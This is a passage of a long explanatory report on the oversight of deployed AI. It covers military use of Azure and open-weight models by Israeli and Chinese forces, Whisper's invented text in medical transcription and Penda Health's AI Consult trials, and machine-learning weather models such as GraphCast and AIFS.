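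Linking a particular strike to a commercial model is even harder. In November 2023 an Israeli airstrike in southern Lebanon hit a family's car, killing three girls and their grandmother. A source who knew about the strike confirmed it was a mistake. An intelligence officer thought AI had probably pinpointed a house and that other intelligence had placed a person there. The military denied using AI during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target. It maintains that its tools produce more targets "but not at the expense of accuracy".

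### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, described one use in more detail. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. Unit 8200 could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. With Azure, it began to store the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

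The arrangement began in late 2021, when the head of the unit met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both then worked together daily on a separate, customised area within Azure. Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several others said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data in Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands, but the documents did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) later put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, which would be about 70% of the total.

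Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had not known about the surveillance. The military told +972 Magazine that Microsoft had never helped it store or process data, but Microsoft's own investigation soon contradicted this.

### What a cloud provider can see

Microsoft had already examined its Israeli contracts. In a May statement, Microsoft (2025) reported that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents, and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what Israel's government does on other companies' clouds.

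The Guardian's article led Microsoft to order a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

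Microsoft and its lawyers relied on the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the military's files. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments to customers.

A provider normally knows who pays for its services, which ones they use, and how much data they store and where. It also has their support requests. Associated Press reporters found that the Israeli military made about 130 in the first ten months of the war. The provider can tell from these records that a customer is transcribing large amounts of speech, but not whose speech it is or whether the transcript led to an air strike.

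The limit on reading content was partly Microsoft's choice, because it promises customers not to read their files in such investigations. Hospitals and banks that use Azure have good reason to want that promise kept. In other arrangements, the provider has no access at all. Emaan Haseem, a former Google engineer, told the Associated Press that she had helped test a "sovereign cloud" that Google could not enter or monitor. She later learned from press reports that Google was building one for Israel, though Google did not answer specific questions about this.

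But privacy does not explain why the first review missed the archive, because the second review found evidence without reading any content, and Microsoft's records already listed a subscription named after an interception unit. The Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* suggests that the staff who knew the most disclosed the least. Some engineers apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence, and Israel-based staff seemed to understand its military purpose, but this did not come out in the first review.

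Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that several of the staff who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. Their sources said the inquiry had examined conflicting loyalties among employees in Tel Aviv. An employee with an Israeli security clearance might also know what a customer was doing but be forbidden to tell headquarters.

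Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of foreign security clearances, periodic checks of how its policies apply, more guidance for employees and an anonymous channel for their concerns. These measures should make it harder for local staff to keep information from headquarters. None of them adds technical monitoring of what military customers do, so Microsoft will still depend largely on employees and journalists to find out.

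### What the withdrawal changed

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article of 6 August, about seven weeks before Microsoft disabled the services. According to GeekWire, the Guardian's sources said the unit planned to transfer the archive to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions. The unit therefore lost access to some of Microsoft's services but probably kept the recordings.

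Microsoft also kept most of its relationship with Israel's defence ministry. Madhyamam, citing Middle East Eye, reports in *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide* that a software licence contract the ministry signed in 2024 runs until 2027.

The investigation led Microsoft's headquarters to examine other military units, and the head of the company's Israeli sales office and several managers left, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The ministry responded by moving much of its technology units' cloud computing to Amazon and Google, which may leave Microsoft supplying mainly desktop software, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

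Google and Amazon may find it harder to withdraw. They supply the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021. *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026) describes documents with terms meant to prevent the companies from withdrawing services even when Israel's use breaches their ordinary rules. It also reports that an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's facial recognition service in early 2024, after telling Amazon about the plan. If so, Amazon did not need to detect the use, and its ability to intervene depended on whether its rules prohibited the use and whether its contract let it enforce them.

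A sudden withdrawal can also do unintended damage. Microsoft's restrictions are complicating a US case against a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the 7 October attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*. Prosecutors are relying on six recordings, and the man has asked the court to halt their authentication.

### Llama in Chinese military research

Meta had even less chance to see what Chinese researchers were doing with its Llama model. In June 2024 six of them, including some from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body, published a paper on a chatbot called ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang described the paper that November in a Reuters report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*. The researchers further trained an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 records of military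 dialogue. They wanted the chatbot to process intelligence and answer questions for people making operational decisions.

The researchers claimed that ChatBIT did better than some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured performance or say whether the military had put ChatBIT into service. The paper is good evidence that researchers linked to the army could adapt Llama and saw a military purpose for it, but not that any officer ever used ChatBIT.

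Meta's policy at the time prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It also argued that one outdated American model mattered little when China was investing so heavily in its own. That argument is probably right about ChatBIT, which was small even for 2024, but it would be weaker for a more capable open model. Meta had no account to close or usage records to examine, and it learned of the use because the researchers published their work.

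### DeepSeek in Chinese procurement

Chinese developers now publish strong open-weight models, so the Chinese army has less need of American ones. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which does not restrict use, so a military unit can download R1 without breaking the developer's rules.

In *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, an October 2025 investigation, Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. The state arms maker Norinco had also presented a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Reuters could not determine whether all the products it found had been built.

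These records support different conclusions. A tender shows that a unit wanted to buy something. A contract award would show that it had found a supplier, and an acceptance report would show that the product had arrived and passed a test. Only evidence from an exercise or an operation would show that soldiers used it. The Norinco vehicle shows that a manufacturer considered DeepSeek worth advertising. The Xi'an figure measures the speed of the assessments, not their accuracy.

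DeepSeek may also have been more involved than Meta. In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said the procurement records of the Chinese army and related organisations mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify that figure. A mention in a tender also does not show that DeepSeek helped the buyer, since the buyer can download the model without asking.

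### What a usage policy can do

The two routes leave a developer or provider with very different powers.

| | Model or service on a provider's cloud | Open-weight model on the army's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a forbidden use | Sometimes, from billing, storage and support records | Only if the user publishes it or someone leaks it |
| Investigate | Yes, but Microsoft did not read customer content | No access to records or users |
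| Cut off | Yes, unless the contract prevents it | No |
| Effect of cutting off | The customer can move to a rival | None |

The hosted route was also weaker in practice than the table suggests. Microsoft had the legal right and technical means to stop the surveillance project, but the project still ran for about three years. Leaks and journalists exposed it, much as a published paper exposed ChatBIT. Microsoft's position differed in that it could act once it knew about the project. Human Rights Watch argues that years of reporting by the United Nations, human rights groups and the press had given the company ample reason to look more closely at its Israeli business.

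OpenAI was in an even weaker position because Microsoft held the customer's account. OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to enforce its policy, but the published reviews do not mention such a request or any role for OpenAI. A developer that sells through another company's cloud needs a contract that requires that company to look for misuse and report it.

### Testing by the army and checks by outsiders

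Supporters of open models can point out that an army that holds the weights can test a system more thoroughly. It can run the model on secret data without sending anything to a supplier, repeat a test as often as it likes, and keep the exact version that passed. No company can suddenly change the model or withdraw it during a battle. These advantages answer some of the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic and help explain why Jack Shanahan wanted the Pentagon to have the weights of its commercial models.

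Even with the weights, the army would still need to run operational tests with its own soldiers, because current methods cannot reliably predict from the weights how a model will behave in a new situation. It can do much of this testing with a hosted model too, as the Pentagon did when it evaluated new versions of Claude. The main benefit of open weights is therefore control over the version and the data. Nothing in Reuters' description of the ChatBIT paper suggests that the researchers used this control to test the chatbot with officers under realistic conditions.

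The opposing argument is that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses every later check, because it can neither recall the model nor see what an army asks the model to do. If the developer finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a warning or a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install the new one.

The two arguments are mostly about protecting different people. Testing protects an army from a model that doesn't work, while a usage policy is meant to protect other people, such as the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded, from an army whose model works as intended. Better tests by the unit might have reduced translation errors, but they would not have stopped the mass surveillance and could have made it more effective. The developer of an open-weight model has a dependable chance to prevent such a use only before it publishes the weights.

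## Speech transcription and diagnostic advice in clinics

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, reached hospitals much as Llama reached Chinese military researchers. OpenAI let anyone download it in September 2022, and software firms later built it into products that write up doctors' consultations, although OpenAI had advised against high-risk uses. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used another OpenAI model for a tool that checks clinicians' decisions. Penda introduced the tool in stages and tested it on its own patients, so outsiders know far more about its mistakes than about those of the Whisper-based products. But the best trial so far has not shown that the tool helps more patients recover.

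### The warning that came with Whisper

OpenAI describes Whisper's uses and limits in a document called a model card. In the copy hosted by Mintlify, a documentation service, OpenAI names AI researchers as the main intended users and does not recommend Whisper for high-risk decisions. In the version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, it strongly recommends that users test Whisper in their own setting before deploying it, and concedes that it cannot restrict a released model to its intended uses.

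Warnings about using Whisper were stricter for some customers than for others. In *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, Fox quotes a company spokesperson who said that OpenAI's policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of Whisper on its own platform. For the downloadable version, OpenAI only recommends against them. Microsoft gives its cloud customers a milder warning in the Azure catalogue entry *openai-whisper-large*, which advises using the model "with caution in high-risk domains".

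It is debatable whether the warning covers medical notes. A supplier can argue that its software only writes down what people said and that the doctor makes the decisions. But another doctor may rely on the note six months later, with no way of knowing that the software invented a drug allergy.

### Why Whisper invents text during silence

Whisper converts sound into numbers and then writes the transcript one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The choice of each token depends on both the sound and the text so far:

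P(text | audio) = P(w₁ | audio) × P(w₂ | w₁, audio) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, audio) × …

When someone speaks clearly, the sound largely determines each word in the transcript. During a pause, the recording contains little to guide the transcription, so the model tends to produce text that was common in its training data. Each invented word then influences the next, so the model can produce a fluent sentence or repeat the same phrase many times.

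In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues describe a speaker who trailed off while retelling Cinderella, after which Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" to the transcript. They suspect that such phrases come from online videos.

### Invented text in one segment out of 70

Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper in April and May 2023 on nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long and ten seconds on average, and ran them through Whisper twice. Invented text usually differed between the two runs, while accurate text stayed much the same, so the researchers looked for segments whose two transcripts differed and contained more text than the speaker had said. They then checked those segments by hand.

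The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Over the two runs, these segments produced 312 faulty transcripts, 38% of which contained something they judged harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness. The method missed any invention that was identical in both runs, so the true rate was probably higher.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for other speakers. Pauses may therefore contribute to the errors, but they are probably not the only cause. Within each group, the faulty segments had only slightly more silence than the rest, and segments with more words were also more likely to contain invented text.

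In spring 2023, Whisper produced faulty transcripts of the 187 segments in 312 of 374 runs. By December, it was inventing text in only 12 of the segments. Chance cannot explain the improvement, which Koenecke and colleagues credit to updates that OpenAI made in November.

Speech-recognition benchmarks can hide this kind of failure. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

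If transcription software misspells ten words in a 1,000-word consultation, its error rate is 1%. The rate is also 1% if the software transcribes every word correctly but adds a ten-word sentence about a treatment nobody mentioned. A reader can often guess what a misspelled word should be, but has no reason to doubt a plausible sentence. The error rate can't be calculated for a silent recording, because it requires dividing by the number of words spoken, which is zero.

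A rate of 1.4% per segment can also mean a much higher rate per consultation. A ten-minute visit contains about 60 segments of ten seconds. If each has the same independent chance p of an invented passage, the chance of at least one in the visit is:

1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰

With p at 1.4%, the result is 57%. With p at 0.1%, it is still about 6%. These figures are only illustrative, because real recordings are continuous and the errors may cluster, but they help explain why users with long recordings reported far more trouble than the 1.4% suggests. A University of Michigan researcher who studied public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected.

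### Medical notes without the recording

*Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation published in October 2024, reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits. Schellmann had also worked on Koenecke's study, so the article and the study are not fully independent.

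Nabla had trained Whisper further on medical language, so Koenecke's rates do not apply directly to its product. The company said it knew that Whisper could invent text and was addressing the problem. Burke and Schellmann did not identify a patient harmed by a Nabla note, but they pointed out that such harm is hard to trace because consultations are confidential.

Catching errors was harder still because Nabla erased the original audio, for what it called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Clinicians had to edit and approve each note, but they could only compare it with their memory of the visit.

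Privacy is a legitimate reason to delete recordings of medical visits. The recordings are highly sensitive, and some patients do not want a technology company to have them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state legislator, refused to sign a form that would have let her child's health network share the audio with outside companies.

A hospital could address much of this concern by keeping recordings from a few consenting patients and deleting them after a check. If reviewers compared 300 recordings with the finished notes and found no invented treatment, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1% of visits, by the rule of three from the discussion of GenAI.mil. At that rate, seven million visits could produce up to 70,000 faulty notes, so a large supplier would need a bigger sample. A sample of 300 would still be enough to reveal a common fault before the hospital relied on the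 product.

### Newer speech models and AI scribes

The figures from 2023 and 2024 are dated, but the weakness persists. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper on recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of those recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% for the same version on a different set of sounds. The large gap suggests that the result depends heavily on the test material, so a clinic would learn most from testing Whisper on recordings of its own rooms.

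Neither figure is an error rate for medical notes, because people talk during most of a consultation. But a doctor may be silent for a while when typing or listening to a patient's chest.

Engineers can reduce the problem considerably. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal signals during transcription and cut the rate on their test from 86.88% to 27.33%, though the model then made slightly more errors on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. An integrator can also filter out silent stretches before they reach the model. A hospital that buys a finished product would have to ask the supplier which of these steps it has taken.

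Switching to another company's model is less certain to help than it seemed in early 2024. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text when they ran their 187 problem segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller firms. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, which favoured its rivals. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four newer models from other developers on files containing only noise, and the models produced text for 25% to 36% of the files. An experimental model built to recognise uncertain sound produced text for 4.5%.

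Developers trained some newer models on Whisper's transcripts, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that this can spread Whisper's faults. The risk may vary by model, since *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper, which was trained this way, invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

After an AI scribe's speech model produces a transcript, a language model turns it into a medical note, and this second step can add errors. Fox describes a comparison in which researchers had GPT-4o and Llama 3 summarise 50 medical notes. GPT-4o's summaries contained incorrect information in 21 cases and Llama 3's in 19. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that a perfect transcript would not guarantee a correct note.

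*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) cites a more encouraging study, a small randomised trial from 2025 in which clinicians in Japan wrote notes with a language model. These notes were better than notes by clinicians alone in every respect the researchers assessed, and accuracy and efficiency did not suffer. Because clinicians helped write each note, the trial offers little support for Nabla's suggestion that its review requirement "could change".

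### How Penda Health built AI Consult

Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check clinicians' typed notes. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice. These officers treat everyone from infants to the elderly, often without a senior colleague to ask.

In 2019, Penda began adding fixed reminders for common conditions to its electronic records. Within a year, alongside other efforts to improve care, staff compliance with guidelines rose from 40% to more than 90%. But the reminders covered only a few conditions. In February 2024, Penda added a button that let clinicians ask a language model for feedback on any visit.

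Penda's quality team then audited 100 randomly chosen cases and rated the model's advice from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 85 answers a 4 or 5 and 14 a neutral 3, and the remaining case had too little information to judge. It found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the button in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

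In the second version, from January 2025, clinicians no longer had to ask. When they finish a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines and examples of good responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. AI Consult is decision support because the clinician can still reject its advice.

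Penda changed many details after trying the tool with staff:

| Problem | When Penda found it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice came after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient | Before launch | The check runs as soon as the clinician leaves a field |
| Acknowledging one red alert could set off another | Before launch | Acknowledgements no longer start a new check |
| Too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories | Before launch | A more lenient threshold |
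| Staff waited in case an alert was coming | Before launch | A green tick when there is no concern |
| Replies slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once | First month of live use | Faster software, with replies in under three seconds on average |

The last fault is a good reason to introduce such tools gradually. Penda had tested the tool extensively, but the delay appeared only under the load of real clinics, and Penda found it by watching clinicians at work.

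### The 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half the clinicians, chosen at random, in each of 15 clinics. The model also ran in the background for the other half, but they did not see its alerts. Penda called this "shadow mode", and it works much like parallel running.

Korom and colleagues report that the study covered 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. They randomly sampled 5,666 visits and had 108 doctors score the patient history, tests, diagnosis and treatment in the records from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The doctors did not know about the tool or which clinicians had used it.

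After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues. These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. Together, the two kinds of figure reveal the underlying error rate:

error rate without the tool = 1 / (visits per error prevented × relative reduction)

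For diagnosis, the error rate without AI Consult is 1 / (18.1 × 0.16), or about 35%, and it falls to 29% with the tool. By the raters' standard, the share of visits with a treatment error falls from about 57% to 49%. The remaining 49% may reflect poor care, incomplete notes or strict raters. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance.

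The raters also saw only the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and their notes became longer, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. Longer notes cannot easily explain all of the improvement, because the raters also found fewer unsuitable prescriptions.

As the developer, OpenAI had an interest in a favourable outcome. It funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper with Penda staff. Random assignment and blinded raters limit how much this could have biased the result, but an independent trial was still the obvious next step.

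Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. In this study, patients who received unsuitable medicines were less likely to look for treatment elsewhere, perhaps because they had been given the medicine they expected.

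### The same tool before and after coaching

During the first month, the tool made little measurable difference to diagnosis or treatment. Treatment errors fell by 4.3%, but the uncertainty range was wide enough to include no effect. About 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, although only one group could see the alerts.

Penda then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and told each clinician how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew to 12.7%.

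Besides coaching, Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted the alerts, so the study cannot show how much each change contributed. Testing only the model's advice would not have revealed the difference, because reviewers already considered most of the red alerts sound in the first month.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of their visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end. But the median consultation took over three minutes longer than in the other group, which is a drawback in a crowded clinic.

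In the first month, a clinician with the tool treated an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who later died. The model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, but the clinician may not have seen them because the software did not yet display red alerts reliably. A young adult with chest pain also died after seeing a clinician without the tool. The model had flagged that case too, but it was running in shadow mode, which hides alerts from the clinician. Shadow mode makes a good comparison possible, but a deployer has to decide beforehand whether anyone should act on a hidden warning of immediate danger.

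### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu and colleagues ran the follow-up study in 16 Penda clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a diagnosis missed. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

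Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it.

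The trial found no significant benefit, but it does not rule out a small one. The researchers had planned for a large effect, a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. They estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to measure a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths.

In 2,000 visits they reviewed, the doctors did find that officers with the tool were more likely to have written an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the trial, puts this improvement in its headline. The evidence is strongest for what officers wrote down, because the trial found no difference in how often they prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed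 high blood pressure.

Its most useful finding for other deployers is that officers often did not fully use the model's mostly good advice. Across 1,000 red alerts, the doctors considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The doctors thought the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of cases.

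The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain this. They wanted to measure its effect in ordinary conditions, whereas Korom and colleagues had measured it during a campaign to promote the tool. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the comparison group had probably already used AI Consult. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

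The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors from Penda held stock options in the company. The trial was still considerably more independent than the first study, and it measured something that matters more to patients than the quality of a record.

Individual patients may have benefited in ways that a 14-day trial would miss. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her find a heart defect. She said that on any other day she would have missed it and sent the child home. A baby with such a defect might seem well two weeks later, so the trial could have counted both a correct referral and a missed diagnosis as successful visits. But one case is not enough to estimate how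 often the tool helps in this way, or how often it leads clinicians to refer healthy children to specialists.

### What each clinic could check

For each of more than 8,000 checks a day, Penda could compare the clinician's notes, the model's reply and the final record, so it could find an ignored warning or a bad suggestion weeks later. Nabla's customers had the finished note but could not go back to the recording. They might notice an invented medicine if it looked strange, but they could not detect a believable error from the note alone.

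Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so device law did not require Penda's precautions. Ethics committees reviewed both studies, but Penda had begun its audits and staged introduction on its own initiative. It also built the tool with its records supplier and could change the alerts itself, an advantage that a hospital buying a finished scribe may lack.

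Penda's record contains what the clinician typed, which may differ from what the patient said. In three of the 12 safety reports from the first study, AI Consult could not have helped because the record lacked the necessary details or the patient left early.

Korom and colleagues suggest that future versions of AI Consult may take notes by voice, which could fill some of the gaps and save clinicians time. But if a speech model added a symptom the patient never mentioned, AI Consult would read it as part of the patient's history and might recommend treatment for it. Penda would then need the recording, or a clinician who remembered the conversation, to discover the error.

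## Machine-learning weather models in national forecasting

A weather service can compare every forecast with the weather that followed. Since 2023, national forecasters have used these comparisons to bring machine-learning models from research papers into daily service, including for the hurricane forecasts that evacuations depend on. The new models had to compete with numerical weather prediction, the conventional method, which uses supercomputers to solve the physical equations of the atmosphere and has improved steadily for decades.

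### How GraphCast makes a forecast

Google DeepMind's GraphCast does not solve those equations. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which combines old observations with a physics model. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, divided the globe into about a million grid points, each with 227 values such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights. From the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, the model calculates what will change in the next six hours:

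weather in six hours = current weather + predicted change

The software then uses the result as the current weather and repeats the calculation. Forty rounds produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip. HRES, ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast at the time, took about an hour.

Lam and colleagues claimed that GraphCast was significantly more accurate than HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of a variable, a height and a lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere. GraphCast was also better at predicting cyclone tracks, and extreme heat five and ten days ahead, though not 12 hours ahead. The researchers left rainfall out of the comparison because ERA5's rainfall data have known biases. They wrote that their approach should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional methods.

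### Testing on past years

The researchers trained candidate models on data from 1979 to 2015 and used data from 2016 and 2017 to choose between them. They looked at data from 2018 to 2021 only after finalizing the design, so they could not tune it to those years.

Lam and colleagues also made sure the two systems had equally recent data. Some ERA5 reconstructions use observations from up to nine hours after the forecast's starting time, while HRES had only three hours of such data, so they started GraphCast only at times of day when both had three hours.

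Forecasters often summarise such comparisons with a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the model / error of a reference forecast)

If a model misses a storm's position by 80 km on average and the reference forecast misses by 100 km, the skill is 1 − 80/100 = 0.2, meaning the model's average error is a fifth smaller. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means the reference was better.

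A forecast's skill score depends heavily on the reference it is compared with. The US National Hurricane Center uses a simple statistical formula based on a storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, with no information about the present atmosphere. In a 2025 comparison of Atlantic forecasts made two days ahead, the centre's official forecasts had a skill of 0.74 against this formula. The same forecasts would score only about 0.25 against ECMWF's physics model.

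### Running the new model beside the old one

A model that performs well on past years may not work every day with live data. In October 2023, ECMWF began running its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), four times a day. It published the forecasts, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF kept running its physics-based system as before, so anyone could compare both sets of forecasts with the actual weather, and no one had to rely on AIFS in the meantime.

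ECMWF made its machine-learning weather model, AIFS, operational on 25 February 2025, after about 16 months of trial runs that produced roughly 2,000 forecasts. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physics models by up to 20% and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. In July it added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that indicates how uncertain the outlook is.

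The first operational version had a fault in its precipitation forecasts that the long trial had not revealed. ECMWF corrected it with a new release on 27 August 2025. Users still had physics-based forecasts during the six months before the fix, because ECMWF runs both systems side by side.

Forecasters can fall back on ECMWF's physics model if AIFS fails, but AIFS also relies on the physics system. ECMWF starts each AIFS forecast from its operational analysis, an estimate of the current weather that the physics system helps to produce. If the physics system failed, AIFS would lose its usual starting point.

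The US weather agency, NOAA, also kept its physics models when it deployed AI models in December 2025. Its staff built the first, AIGFS, by further training a Google DeepMind model, as Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*. A second system produces an ensemble of 31 forecasts with 9% of the computing resources its physics counterpart uses, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. A third combines the AI and physics ensembles, and it consistently beat both in early tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). That result is a good reason to keep the old model even when the new one is better on average.

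### The 2025 hurricane season

The National Hurricane Center had less time to become familiar with its new model. Google's engineers developed their cyclone model with scientists from the centre and Colorado State University, according to KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025). Norcross (2026) writes in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that Google let outside specialists run the model on past storms before the season. The centre and its partners did their own tests before forecasters used any AI tool for operational decisions, and AI guidance entered operations in late June 2025.

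Forecasters at first treated the DeepMind model as one source among many. By October they trusted it enough to predict that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5, the highest category, while its winds were still 80 mph. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* attributes this prediction largely to the model. Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm almost three days later.

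One storm is weak evidence, so the season's official verification matters more. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with the "best track", the path and strength that the centre reconstructed for each storm after it ended. The table gives the average Atlantic position error in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

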